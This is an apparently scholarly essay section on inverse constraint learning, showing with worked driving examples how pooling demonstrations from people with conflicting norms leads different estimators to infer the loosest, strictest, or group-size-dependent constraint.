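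Pooling is useful when the demonstrators share a norm. Kim et al. pool demonstrations of different tasks to avoid over-conservative constraints. Their multi-task algorithm first discards every candidate constraint that any expert violates. This removes false prohibitions if the experts agree about safety, as Kim et al. assume, but it also removes real ones if they disagree.

### A safety guarantee that depends on agreement

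The problem also arises outside maximum entropy methods. Lindner and colleagues' Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) needs no model of how the demonstrators choose. It describes each demonstrator's policy π (their way of choosing actions) by its expected features f(π), a list of averages such as the average time spent in a bus lane. Each true constraint limits a weighted sum of these averages, φ · f(π) ≤ ξ.

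CoCoRL treats a policy as safe if its expected features are a weighted average of the demonstrators':

f(π) = λ₁ f(π₁) + … + λₖ f(πₖ), where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

With one demonstration, the safe set is a single point in feature space. With two, it is the line segment between their points, and with more, it is the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points.

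Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in this set satisfies every true constraint. This holds because each demonstration satisfies φ · f(πᵢ) ≤ ξ, and an average of numbers that are all at most ξ is also at most ξ. They also show that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. The demonstrators may be bad at the task and may want different things, but the theorem requires every demonstration to satisfy every true constraint.

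Suppose that premise does not hold. Let x be the share of trips on which a driver uses the bus lane and y the share on which they drive past the school. Ann's norm is y ≤ 0 and Ben's is x ≤ 0. If each always takes the shortcut they accept, their expected features are (1, 0) for Ann and (0, 1) for Ben. CoCoRL's safe set is the line segment between these two points. Every point strictly between them, such as the midpoint (½, ½), breaks both norms. The proof fails at its first step because Ben's demonstration violates Ann's constraint. If Ann's demonstration has weight λ, the average value of y is 1 − λ, which is above zero for any λ below 1.

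Under the theorem, rules that both drivers respect still hold, but only on average. Neither driver takes more than one shortcut per trip, so every policy on the line satisfies x + y ≤ 1, and CoCoRL excludes a car that takes both shortcuts every time. In this respect it is stricter than maximum-entropy inference. However, a car that takes both shortcuts on half its trips and the main road on the rest also has features (½, ½), so CoCoRL counts it as safe even though half its trips follow the route that both drivers forbid.

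A planner doesn't need such a mixture if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, because some demonstrator's own behaviour is always among the best options in the hull. Lindner and colleagues point out that picking the best demonstrated policy then gives the same result as CoCoRL. Ann and Ben's example is a tie, since every policy on the line averages eight minutes. If the city also limited each shortcut to half of a car's trips, only the midpoint would still be allowed. So the danger is greatest when the new task or environment differs from the ones in the demonstrations, which is also when a learned constraint is most useful.

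The hull doesn't depend on how many people hold each norm. A thousand copies of Ann and one Ben produce the same line as one of each. To keep the calculation manageable, Lindner and colleagues build the hull by starting with a random demonstration and repeatedly adding the one farthest from the set so far. A demonstration from someone with an unusual norm is therefore likely to be added early.

In an appendix they also identify policies that must be *unsafe*, assuming that each demonstrator did as well as the shared constraints permit. Disagreement can reverse this result. Suppose two drivers both enjoy speed, but one averages 5 and the other 8 because their norms allow no more. The method assumes that the first driver was free to average 8, so it infers from the choice of 5 that this driver prefers to go slowly. A driver with that preference would have gone even slower if the constraints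 had allowed it. The method therefore classifies any average speed below 5 as unsafe and everything from 5 to 8 as safe.

Lindner and colleagues' experiments do not test any of this, because they generated all the demonstrations under shared constraints. In ten-by-ten grids, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies. In a driving simulator, it learned from left and right turns at an intersection and then drove straight across safely, though it sometimes found no usable policy and defaulted to standing still. Lindner and colleagues list the assumption of safe demonstrations as one of the method's main limitations. Kim et al. make the opposite criticism, that a learner confined to mixtures of past behaviour may perform very badly on a new task. When norms cross, the method can have both problems, because it can be too permissive where demonstrators disagree while still being too restrictive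 about behaviour nobody has tried.

### Would richer constraints prevent this?

An engineer might blame the crude constraints rather than the pooling. A constraint on whole trips could allow either shortcut but forbid taking both. This works well in the route example, where the data from 20 trips are about 127,000 times as likely under such a constraint as under no constraint.

Some existing methods can learn rules of this kind. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, infer yes-or-no specifications that can depend on everything the demonstrator has done so far. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, learn constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter the side street after using the bus lane". A genetic algorithm proposes formulas, and a reinforcement learner looks for the most rewarding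 behaviour that satisfies them. Cho and colleagues describe the space of possible formulas as combinatorially large. An analyst could instead keep an ordinary constraint and add a flag to the state to record whether the car has used the bus lane, but twenty such flags would multiply the number of states by about a million.

Richer constraints also need more data. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) gives the standard result that the number of examples a closure needs is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The tolerated error rate is ε, the tolerated chance of exceeding it is δ, and d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of trips that its rules can divide into allowed and forbidden in every possible way. With 20 features, d is 20 for bans on single features and 190 for bans on pairs, so the second family needs roughly eight times as much data at δ = 0.05.

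That figure allows for a small share of errors, which can include rare combinations. If drivers use each of two shortcuts on 1 per cent of trips, independently of each other, both appear in one trip in 10,000. The analyst would need about 30,000 trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the combination at least once, and the tightest constraint would forbid it until it appeared. Scobee and Sastry's threshold would prevent this false ban, but it would also reject a real ban on anything so rare.

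Differences in taste can also produce false bans. If no trajectory in the experiment by Shah and colleagues had crossed both grass and rocks, a method that could forbid combinations might have inferred that crossing both was banned.

Examples of forbidden behaviour would help to settle such cases. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) reports that most methods for inferring temporal logic formulas require them, although its own method does not. But Ann and Ben would label the same trips differently, so the analyst would have to choose whose labels to use. Zhang and colleagues generate artificial violations, which need no labels, and the six-minute route would count as one. However, their constraint also judges one state and action at a time, so it could not forbid the route without forbidding one of the shortcuts.

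The analyst could also ask for more informative trips. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) does this by choosing start and goal points expected to produce demonstrations where the constraint is most uncertain. Repeatedly asking for trips on which both shortcuts save time would show whether Ann or Ben ever combines them. But if a third driver who accepts both shortcuts answered one request, that single trip would remove the ban for everyone.

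Even with unlimited data from Ann and Ben alone, the best constraint on whole trips would allow every route that either of them accepts. Ann would still object whenever the car drove past the school, and Ben would object whenever it used the bus lane. If the car used the bus lane on Monday and drove past the school on Tuesday, it would obey the constraint on both days, but neither of them would accept both trips.

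## Estimators that learn the strictest norm

Maximum-entropy inference returns the loosest norm because a single recorded trip is enough for it to permit a behavior for everyone. Other estimators also use the options a demonstrator passed up, so one refusal can lead them to rule out an option for everyone. If a driver in a hurry stays at speed 5 when the car could do 8, such an estimator may infer that nobody should drive at 8.

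### Inference by exclusion

The idea goes back to the 2018 integer program of Chou and colleagues, which assumes that every faster trip a near-optimal demonstrator passed up contains something forbidden. If O(z) is 1 when cell z is unsafe and 0 when it is safe, the program searches for values that meet two conditions:

Safety: Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells on each recorded trip, so all of them are safe

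Exclusion: Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells on each faster trip, so at least one of them is unsafe

In a small test, Chou and colleagues hid a U-shaped obstacle in a five-by-five grid, which has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible maps of safe and unsafe cells. After four demonstrations, 256 maps satisfied the safety condition, and only three of those also satisfied the exclusion condition. No further task could have distinguished those three, because no shorter path ran through exactly one of the two uncertain cells.

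When several maps remain, Chou and colleagues look for cells that are unsafe in all of them. They take each unvisited cell in turn, declare it safe, and check whether the program still has a solution. If it does not, they call the cell guaranteed unsafe. The guarantee assumes that one constraint governs all the demonstrations, as it did in the grid.

### Two drivers and no solution

Suppose the drivers in the speed example are all in a hurry and go exactly as fast as their norms allow. Every cautious trip is then at 5 and every fast trip at 8. Each trip uses only one speed, so it is always clear which cell made a faster trip unacceptable.

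| Speed | From a cautious trip at 5 | From a fast trip at 8 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | nothing | nothing | undecided |
| 5 | safe | nothing | safe |
| 6 and 7 | unsafe | nothing | unsafe |
| 8 | unsafe | safe | contradiction |
| 9 and 10 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

The program has a solution when it uses only one group's trips. If the candidates are caps, the cautious trips give a cap of 5 and the fast trips a cap of 8. The pooled program has no solution, because O(8) would have to be both 0 and 1.

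To get an answer, the analyst has to drop either the safety condition or the exclusion condition at speed 8. Dropping the safety condition forbids speeds 6 to 10, which is the cautious norm. Dropping the exclusion condition allows 8, and a cap that allows 8 also allows 6 and 7, so the result is the fast norm. (An algorithm that can forbid individual speeds would allow 8 but still forbid 6 and 7, unless somebody had driven at them.) The recordings are the same in both cases, so the inferred norm depends on which condition the analyst drops.

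An engineer may make this choice just to get the program to run. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) extend the method to constraints of a known shape, such as boxes. They note that the program may have no solution if the demonstrations are imperfect or the search for more efficient alternatives is inaccurate. They therefore let the program break exclusion conditions, but as few as possible, while still treating everything on a recorded trip as safe.

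With mixed norms, this remedy selects the loosest norm. The safety conditions rule out every cap below 8. A cap of 8 breaks three exclusion conditions for each cautious trip, at speeds 6, 7 and 8, and higher caps break more. The best cap is therefore 8, however many cautious trips there are. Chou and colleagues used the remedy on five demonstrations in which a person guided a simulated robot arm in virtual reality. The same limits on the gripper's position and tilt applied in all five, so the slack only had to account for clumsiness and modelling error.

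An analyst could equally keep every exclusion condition and let the program break as few safety conditions as possible. This selects a cap of 5, again regardless of the size of the groups. If the program may break either kind of condition and counts all violations equally, a cap of 5 produces one violation per fast trip and a cap of 8 produces three per cautious trip. The program then selects the stricter cap unless fast drivers make more than three-quarters of the trips.

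In their survey, Liu and colleagues contrast a minimal constraint with a "worst-case (pessimistic)" one that permits only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. This is the closest published parallel to the contrast between the loosest and the strictest norm, but their experts all share one constraint, and the two inferred constraints differ over behaviour that no expert has shown. When demonstrators disagree, the contrast between the loosest and the strictest norm follows from the definitions of the estimators, though no published paper appears to state it.

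### Making allowance for imperfect drivers

The program can also allow for imperfect demonstrators from the start. Suppose a trip at speed v takes 120/v minutes, so 24 minutes at speed 5 and 15 at speed 8. If demonstrators may take up to a fraction δ longer than the best permitted trip, the program treats an alternative as forbidden only if it takes less than the recorded time divided by 1 + δ.

At δ = 0.1, a cautious trip still excludes anything under 21.8 minutes, which rules out speed 6, at 20 minutes, and every higher speed. The contradiction disappears only when δ reaches 0.6, because 24/1.6 is 15 minutes, the time a trip takes at speed 8. The cautious trips then exclude speeds 9 and 10 but not 8, and the only cap that fits is 8. In effect, the analyst has reinterpreted the cautious drivers as people who would accept speed 8 but take 60 per cent longer than they need to. If δ reaches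 1, their trips exclude nothing.

A margin that is reasonable for clumsiness may be far too small to allow for disagreement between demonstrators. When Chou and colleagues recorded people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees, they treated any alternative with a cost at least 10 per cent lower as certainly unsafe. For smaller differences, the probability that the alternative was unsafe fell gradually to zero. With this margin, a trip at speed 5 would still count as conclusive evidence against speed 8.

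### What a contradiction can reveal

An unsolvable program is a useful warning that drivers may have different norms, but their trips can contradict each other for other reasons. If drivers choose at random among the speeds they allow, as in the original speed example, one cautious driver may travel at 3 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday. An estimator that treats each trip as exactly optimal would infer from Monday's trip that speed 5 is forbidden, which contradicts Tuesday's trip.

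An analyst who knows who drove each trip can run the program separately for each driver. If a driver's own trips clash, the driver is probably careless, or the analyst has misjudged how much the driver cares about time. If each driver is consistent and the clash appears only when the trips are combined, different norms become a better explanation, though one driver may instead have had a slower car or less reason to hurry.

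The analyst also has to check the pooled program for contradictions before using the test for guaranteed-unsafe cells. If the program has no solution, it will still have none after the analyst declares another cell safe. The test would therefore label every unvisited speed as guaranteed unsafe, including speeds 1 to 4, which nobody objects to. The 2019 version of the method also tests for guaranteed safety, and on a contradictory program it would label every speed as both guaranteed safe and guaranteed unsafe.

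Mixed norms don't always produce a contradiction. Suppose Ann's fastest route to the hospital runs past the school and then over a bridge. She refuses to drive past the school, so she takes the ring road. From her trip alone, the program can infer that the school street or the bridge is unsafe, but not which. Ben's fastest route to the shops runs past the school but not over the bridge, and he takes it. Once the analyst adds his trip, the school street counts as safe, which leaves the bridge as the only explanation for Ann's detour.

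The pooled program has solutions, and in all of them the bridge is unsafe, even though neither Ann nor Ben objects to it. Maximum-entropy inference can also forbid harmless things, but it does so because nobody had a reason to do them. Here the ban comes from combining Ann's refusal with Ben's permission. More trips of the same kind would not remove it, and somebody would have to drive over the bridge.

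### Forbidding whatever any group forbids

An analyst who knows which group each trip belongs to can find the strictest norm more directly, by inferring a constraint for each group separately, by any method, and then forbidding whatever any group forbids. In the speed example, maximum-entropy inference gives a cap of 5 for the cautious drivers and 8 for the fast ones. The union of their prohibitions forbids speeds 6 to 10 for everyone.

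These estimators forbid whatever any group forbids, whereas pooling under maximum entropy forbids only what every group forbids. Adding a group can therefore add prohibitions but never remove any, which is the reverse of its effect under maximum entropy. If one driver never exceeds speed 2, the cap is 2 for everybody.

Errors accumulate in the same direction, toward a stricter norm. Suppose ten drivers all have the fast norm, and the analyst treats each as a separate group with three recorded trips. If they choose uniformly among speeds 1 to 8, each has a one in eight chance of making all three trips at 4 or below. There is then a 74 per cent chance that at least one of them does so, which makes the combined cap 4 or lower. Pooling the same 30 trips would give a cap of 8 about 98 per cent of the time. When people share a norm, splitting the data into small groups and combining the prohibitions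 inferred from each can produce a norm much stricter than anyone's.

With crossing norms, the union is stricter than any one group's norm, even if the analyst infers each norm perfectly. Ann forbids the side street past the school and Ben forbids the bus lane, so the union leaves only the main road for both stages, which takes ten minutes. Both accept this route, but each knows an eight-minute route they would rather take.

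If roadworks close the main road in the first stage, every remaining route starts in the bus lane, so the union forbids the whole journey. In general, the union rules out a task when every available trajectory contains something that at least one group forbids. With nested norms, this cannot happen on a task that the strictest group has completed, because its own behaviour remains allowed. It can happen on a new task. For example, a cap of 5 rules out every legal speed on a motorway with a minimum of 6.

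Every option can be blocked even when any two people could agree on one. This happens if there are three roads into town and each of three drivers refuses a different one. The risk grows quickly with the number of people. Suppose there are five separate routes and each driver independently refuses each route with probability 10 per cent. The chance that every route is refused by at least one driver is about 12 per cent with 10 drivers and 81 per cent with 30, even though a typical driver accepts at least four of the five.

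### Keeping only what every group does

A still more cautious analyst might allow only behaviour that appears in every group's recordings. This needs no model of rewards or constraints, but it doesn't distinguish what people refuse to do from what they have no reason to do. If all drivers go as fast as their norms allow, cautious drivers always drive at 5 and fast drivers always at 8. No speed appears in both groups' recordings, so the analyst forbids all ten speeds, although both groups accept speeds 1 to 5.

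Some randomness in drivers' choices helps only a little. If each step up in speed doubles a driver's chance of choosing it, a fast driver travels at 5 or below on about 12 per cent of trips. A sample of ten trips by fast drivers then has a 27 per cent chance of including none that slow, in which case the two groups again have no speeds in common.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) analyses a related procedure for AI models that generate text or other outputs. Some of the models may be unsafe, and nobody knows which. The algorithm favours outputs that enough of the models are likely to produce, and it abstains if it cannot find one. How often it abstains depends on the models' *overlap*:

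overlap = Σ minᵢ pᵢ(y)

The overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs y, of the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to y. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ, or about 0.5 per cent after 50 attempts.

In the original speed example, the lower of the two groups' probabilities is 0.125 for each of speeds 1 to 5 and zero for the rest, so the overlap between the groups is 0.625. If everyone drives as fast as their norm allows, the overlap is zero, and a car that used only speeds shown by both groups would never drive. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes permanent abstention as "safe but useless". Abstaining might not be safe for a car already in traffic, since other people may also forbid stopping.

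### Several imperfect demonstrators with one objective

Intersection can also apply to explanations of behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use it to infer an unknown reward from several people, none of whom is fully competent. For each demonstrator k, the analyst declares a slack εₖ, which is the most reward that this person could be losing through imperfect behaviour. The method keeps every reward function that is compatible with all these declarations:

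R = { r : max r·d − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k }

Here dₖ lists the share of time that demonstrator k spends on each state and action, with later steps counting for less, so r·dₖ is the demonstrator's average reward. The maximum is over everything an agent could do in the environment. Rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1, which fixes their scale.

Adding a demonstrator adds a condition, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks if the new demonstrator's slack is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new one spends outside those pairs. Suppose the earlier demonstrators are cautious drivers who have used speeds 1 to 5, and the new one is a fast driver who spends three-eighths of the time at speeds 6 to 8. The threshold is then 0.375/5 = 0.075.

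The proof identifies a reward that the new demonstrator rules out. Here, that reward is 0.2 at each of speeds 1 to 5 and zero at higher speeds. The fast driver would average 0.125 under it, a shortfall of 0.075, so any smaller declared slack excludes it. If everyone shares one objective, excluding this reward is progress because it removes a false explanation. But if the cautious drivers really do object to speeds above 5, the excluded reward was a fair description of what they want.

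Kim and colleagues compare the method with a maximum-entropy baseline that fits a single reward to all the demonstrations. They prove that the baseline's error can stay above a fixed amount even on data from which their own method recovers the right behaviour almost exactly. The proof uses only two actions. One good demonstrator nearly always takes the better action and has a small declared slack. Several bad demonstrators always take the worse action and have the maximum declared slack of 1, so they impose no restriction on the set of rewards. The baseline still fits their choices, and with enough bad demonstrators it gives the worse action the higher reward. If the baseline is set to treat all demonstrators as equally random, at a standard setting, three bad demonstrators are enough to put the worse action ahead by 0.9 out of a possible 1.

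This failure differs from learning the loosest norm. When the baseline fits rewards, every action keeps some positive probability, so no single trip can rule out an explanation, and large groups pull the estimate towards themselves. A hard constraint gives forbidden trips zero probability, so one fast driver can outweigh any number of cautious ones.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and ignored the others. They measured how far the truly optimal behaviour scored below the best possible behaviour under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the baseline. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems from five demonstrators, each of whom could use one of five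 tools correctly. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the baseline.

These demonstrators differ in what they know, but they all want to reach the same goal or get the same sum right. The theory also requires a shared goal, because it assumes that there is one true reward and that the declared slacks never exclude it. It covers rewards rather than constraints, and does not describe people who disagree about what is acceptable.

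The basic version of the method never produces an empty intersection, which could in principle reveal such a disagreement, as the unsolvable integer program does. A reward that is the same for everything makes every demonstrator optimal, so it always remains in the set. If cautious drivers always travel at 5, fast drivers always travel at 8, and the declared slacks are zero, the set contains the rewards that make 5 and 8 equally good and no other speed better. A planner using such a reward could pick 8 without any sign that half the drivers object.

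The intersection can become empty once the analyst adds comparisons, which Kim and colleagues suggest doing to exclude uninformative rewards. If cautious drivers report that a trip at 5 is better than a trip at 8 by at least 0.1, and fast drivers report the opposite, no single reward satisfies both. This suggests that the drivers don't share one objective, as the analyst had assumed. The set can also be empty because the analyst declared too little slack or demanded too large a margin, so it is worth checking who supplied the conflicting conditions.

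### Better alternatives as examples of what is forbidden

Zhang and colleagues apply inference by exclusion using a neural network that gives each state and action a score c, where a positive score means forbidden. Training lowers positive scores on recorded trips. On the higher-reward variations that the method generates, it raises the average score towards a positive margin. A lemma justifies this by showing that if the expert's trip is the best the constraint permits, any trip with a higher reward must break the constraint somewhere.

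The lemma applies to one expert and that expert's constraint. If a cautious driver travels at 5, an alternative at 8 breaks the cautious driver's norm, but we can't infer anything from this about the fast driver's norm. In a pooled dataset, training would push the score for speed 8 down because of the fast trips and up because of the cautious ones. Both pressures are penalties with finite weights, so the conflict doesn't cause an error, and the network learns a compromise score.

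A simplified calculation indicates where the compromise would fall. Let A be the share of recorded trips at speed 8 and B the share of better alternatives at speed 8. With the weights that Zhang and colleagues use for their simulated robots, the main penalties on the score at that speed are

10A · max(c, 0)² + 0.1A · |c| + B · max(1 − c, 0)²

The first two terms come from the recorded trips and the last from the alternatives. The squared penalty on positive scores is almost flat near zero, so it does little to keep a score from becoming slightly positive. Only the small middle term pushes the score down there, and the best score is above zero whenever B is more than a twentieth of A.

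If the alternatives are random choices among the ten speeds, this happens once cautious drivers make up about 10 per cent of trips. The network then forbids speeds 6 to 10 for everyone, so it has learned the strictest norm from a small minority. The calculation gives each speed its own score and leaves out other parts of the training objective, including one that relates the slope of the constraint to the slope of the reward, so it shows a tendency rather than a firm prediction. Zhang and colleagues did not test mixed norms.

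Their experiments do show how strongly training on better alternatives favours prohibition, even when every demonstration obeys the same constraint. They applied the constraints learned on five simulated robot tasks to a separate set of movements. The true constraints allowed 53 per cent of these on average. A network trained only on better alternatives allowed none of the movements. One trained only on the demonstrations allowed 71 per cent and was too permissive on four of the five tasks. The full method allowed 40 per cent and was stricter than the true constraint on every task.

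Zhang and colleagues also give a version for constraints of a known form, such as a cap whose value is the only unknown. It requires every recorded trip to satisfy the constraint, then looks for the value under which the demonstrators are closest to optimal. In the speed example, the fast trips rule out any cap below 8. Of the remaining caps, only 8 explains why the fast drivers go no faster, so the method returns 8. Switching from this version to the neural network could therefore change the inferred norm from the fast drivers' to the cautious drivers', even with the same data.

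## Estimators whose answer depends on group size

One fast trip can set the cap for everyone under hard likelihood, and one cautious trip can do so under strict exclusion. Many estimators that use noise models, neural networks or averages fall between these extremes. They permit speeds 6 to 8 only if fast drivers make a large enough share of the trips, and the required share varies widely between estimators.

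The table gives the share for six estimators with unlimited data. In the first column of figures, all speeds earn the same reward, as in the original speed example. In the second, drivers are in a hurry, and each step up in speed doubles exp(R). The figures are idealised calculations, not experimental results, and assume that each estimator finds its best answer exactly.

| Estimator | Fast share needed, equal rewards | Fast share needed, drivers in a hurry |
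|---|---|---|
| Hard likelihood | any (one trip at 8) | any (one trip at 8) |
| Likelihood, with 5% of choices uniform over all speeds | 33% | 36% |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence | 39% | 45% |
| Soft permissibility, cut at one half | 62% | 89% |
| Balanced classifier against a driver with no norm, cut at one half | 80% | 25% |
| Exclusion that overrides recorded visits | no result | never |

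Exclusion gives no result in the first column because it needs some trips to be better than others.

### Likelihood with room for mistakes

Suppose the analyst assumes that drivers follow the cap on 95 per cent of trips and pick any of the ten speeds at random on the rest:

P(v | cap of k) = 0.95/k + 0.005 if v ≤ k, and 0.005 if v > k

A trip above the cap is now unlikely but not impossible, so it no longer rules the cap out. A trip at 6, 7 or 8 is about 25 times as likely under a cap of 8 as under a cap of 5. A trip at 5 or below is about 1.6 times as likely under a cap of 5. It therefore takes about seven trips at 5 or below to outweigh one above 5, and the inferred cap jumps straight from 5 to 8 once more than 12.4 per cent of trips exceed 5. Fast drivers exceed 5 on 37.5 per cent of their trips, so they have to make about a third of all trips to cause the jump.

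The threshold depends heavily on the assumed error rate. It is a fast share of 24 per cent if the error rate is 1 per cent, and 49 per cent if the error rate is 20 per cent. An analyst could estimate the error rate from the same list, but would then be counting disagreement between drivers as error. If 40 per cent of trips come from fast drivers, the best fit is a cap of 5 with an error rate of 30 per cent. The threshold is about 48 per cent when the error rate is estimated this way.

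### Covering both groups or choosing one

The reverse divergence, D(p_C ‖ p), penalises a constraint for predicting trips that are rare in the pool. A cap of 8 puts three-eighths of its probability on speeds 6 to 8, so it is penalised heavily when those speeds are rare. It has the lowest divergence once each speed from 1 to 5 is less than 3.5 times as common as each speed from 6 to 8, which happens when the fast share passes 39 per cent.

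Ke and colleagues place several imitation methods on this scale. Behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's action in each state, minimises the forward divergence, which pushes the policy to cover everything that experts do. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to fool a classifier, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They describe this divergence as covering too, but its penalty for missing a behaviour is finite, so GAIL can ignore a small group. In the speed example, GAIL switches from a cap of 5 to a cap of 8 when the fast share reaches about 33 per cent.

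They also link DAgger, which asks an expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, to total variation. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Under this measure, the best cap here is 5 when fast demonstrators make up no more than a third of the total, 6 up to 57 per cent, 7 up to 71 per cent, and 8 beyond that. When the groups are equal in size, the best cap is therefore 6, which is no demonstrator's norm.

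### A number between forbidden and allowed

Searching through combinations of prohibitions is impractical when states and actions are continuous. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace Scobee and Sastry's yes-or-no constraint with a neural network ζ(s, a) that outputs a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means allowed and a value near 0 means forbidden. The probability of a trip is proportional to exp(R(τ)) times the product of ζ over its steps. To raise the likelihood of the demonstrations, training follows the gradient

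average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the model's own trips

The first term raises ζ where the demonstrators go, and the second lowers it where the model goes. If the network is flexible enough, the two balance when the model makes each trip as often as the demonstrators do. In the speed example this gives

ζ(v) ∝ p(v) / exp(R(v))

where p(v) is the frequency of speed v in the pooled list. The likelihood determines only the ratios between these values. Anwar and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls ζ towards 1, so assume that speeds 1 to 5 get a value of 1. If f is the fast share and all speeds earn the same reward, speeds 6 to 8 then get f/(1.6 − 0.6f). This is 0.06 when fast drivers make 10 per cent of trips, 0.38 when they make half and 0.85 when they make 90 per cent.

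An analyst who wants a yes-or-no rule has to pick a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule permits speeds 6 to 8 once the fast share reaches 62 per cent. With a cut-off of 0.1 it permits them from 15 per cent, and with a cut-off of 0.9 from 94 per cent. The same network can therefore yield either group's norm, depending on a cut-off that the analyst may have chosen for convenience.

In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues describe this kind of output as the probability that an action is safe, meaning within what experts do. That reading is reasonable when all the experts share a norm and the analyst is unsure what it is. With two equal groups, the value of 0.38 for speed 8 reflects a mix of norms rather than uncertainty, since half the trips come from people who accept that speed and half from people who reject it.

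Reward also changes the threshold. When drivers are in a hurry, cautious drivers travel at 5 on about half their trips, while fast drivers do so on about 6 per cent. Cautious trips are therefore concentrated at speeds that fast drivers seldom use. The model fits this concentration by lowering ζ at higher speeds, and the threshold rises to 89 per cent. Under hard likelihood, hurry had the opposite effect because it made a recorded trip at 8 more likely.

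### Classifiers and the choice of comparison

A simpler approach trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from trips by some other policy, then forbids whatever looks more like the other policy. With equal numbers of trips from each source, the best classifier outputs

D(v) = p(v) / (p(v) + u(v))

where u(v) is how often the comparison policy chooses speed v. The output reaches one half when the demonstrators choose v at least as often as the comparison policy does. A uniform policy uses each speed on 10 per cent of trips, and the pool uses each of speeds 6 to 8 on f/8 of trips, so the fast share has to reach 80 per cent. At a fast share of 70 per cent, more than a quarter of all recorded trips exceed 5, and the classifier still forbids them.

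If drivers are in a hurry, a driver with no norm chooses 9 or 10 on three trips in four and seldom uses 6 to 8, so a fast share of 25 per cent is enough to match that driver's use of 6 to 8. If drivers dislike speed, so that each step up halves exp(R), the threshold is above 99 per cent. The threshold also depends on the balance of the training data. With twice as many demonstrations as comparison trips, the 80 per cent threshold falls to 40 per cent.

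*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* chooses the constraint that maximises the learner's cost minus the expert's. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the best choice is to assign a cost of 1 wherever the learner goes more often than the expert. This gives the same boundary as the classifier. Without a simulator, an analyst needs a fixed comparison dataset instead. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method, ICSDICE, that uses recordings from policies that may break the constraint. Whoever assembles those recordings also determines what share of the demonstrators a group must make up for its behaviour to count as acceptable.

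Anwar and colleagues found that classifiers can forbid too much even when the demonstrators agree. They learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and applied it to two others, a simple point robot and a four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Robots trained under constraints from a plain classifier and a GAIL-style method never broke the true constraint, but they got less reward than robots that ignored it. Only the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' own method let the new robots perform as well as an expert.

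### What retraining the policy changes

The figures for soft permissibility assume that the model's trips follow the likelihood formula exactly. In practice, Anwar and colleagues train a policy to earn reward while keeping its average cost, 1 − ζ, below a very small budget, then update ζ by comparing that policy's trips with the demonstrations, and repeat.

The budget can change the answer a lot. Suppose it is 0.01 and fast drivers make 10 per cent of trips, so the pool exceeds speed 5 on 3.75 per cent of trips. As long as the policy exceeds 5 less often than that, the updates raise ζ at speeds 6 to 8. The policy can match the pool within its budget only if each such trip counts for at most 0.01/0.0375, or 0.27, against the budget. ζ must therefore rise to about 0.73, which is above a cut-off of one half, whereas the likelihood formula gave 0.06. With this budget, speeds 6 to 8 pass the cut-off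 when fast drivers make about 5 per cent of trips, rather than 62 per cent, so retraining has moved the estimator close to the loosest norm.

This calculation assumes that training converges. Anwar and colleagues reuse trips from older policies to save time and stop an update early if the policies drift too far apart, so a real run may end with a different result.

Retraining affects a plain classifier differently. If the policy comes to drive exactly as the pool does, p(v) and u(v) are equal, and the classifier outputs one half at every speed the pool uses. A cut-off of one half then cannot separate these speeds, and small training errors determine which ones the analyst forbids.

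Liu and colleagues' benchmark comes close to a test of mixed demonstrations. They made simulated experts take random actions, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations broke the true constraint at some point. The classifier and the GAIL-style method did worst. The neural version of maximum entropy was the most robust, but its performance fell sharply at 80 per cent. On the robot whose results they show, the reward favoured moving into the forbidden area, so this ranking agrees with the second column of the table, where the classifier fails long before soft permissibility does. But all the methods retrained their policies, and by the calculation above, that should have made soft permissibility fail early.

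The experiment cannot show which effect dominates, because it tested random slips rather than a second norm. An expert who strays for a few steps leaves fewer forbidden actions in the data than one who considers them acceptable. Even with clean data, the maximum-entropy method's policy broke the constraint in 40 per cent of test runs on the same robot.

### Limits on average cost

Some methods learn a limit on average cost rather than which actions are forbidden. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* gives the example of using at most 3 units of energy on average across all trips.

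Pooling turns differences between people into differences between trips. Suppose 90 per cent of trips come from people who use 2 units each time, and 10 per cent from people who use 10. The pooled average is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8

No trip uses 2.8 units, and neither group averages 2.8. The pooled average satisfies a limit of 3 even though one group uses more than three times that amount on every trip. If the analyst takes 2.8 as the limit on average use, a robot could use 2.8 units on each trip, or 28 units on one trip in ten and none on the others. Each percentage point added to the share of heavy users raises the limit by 0.08 units.

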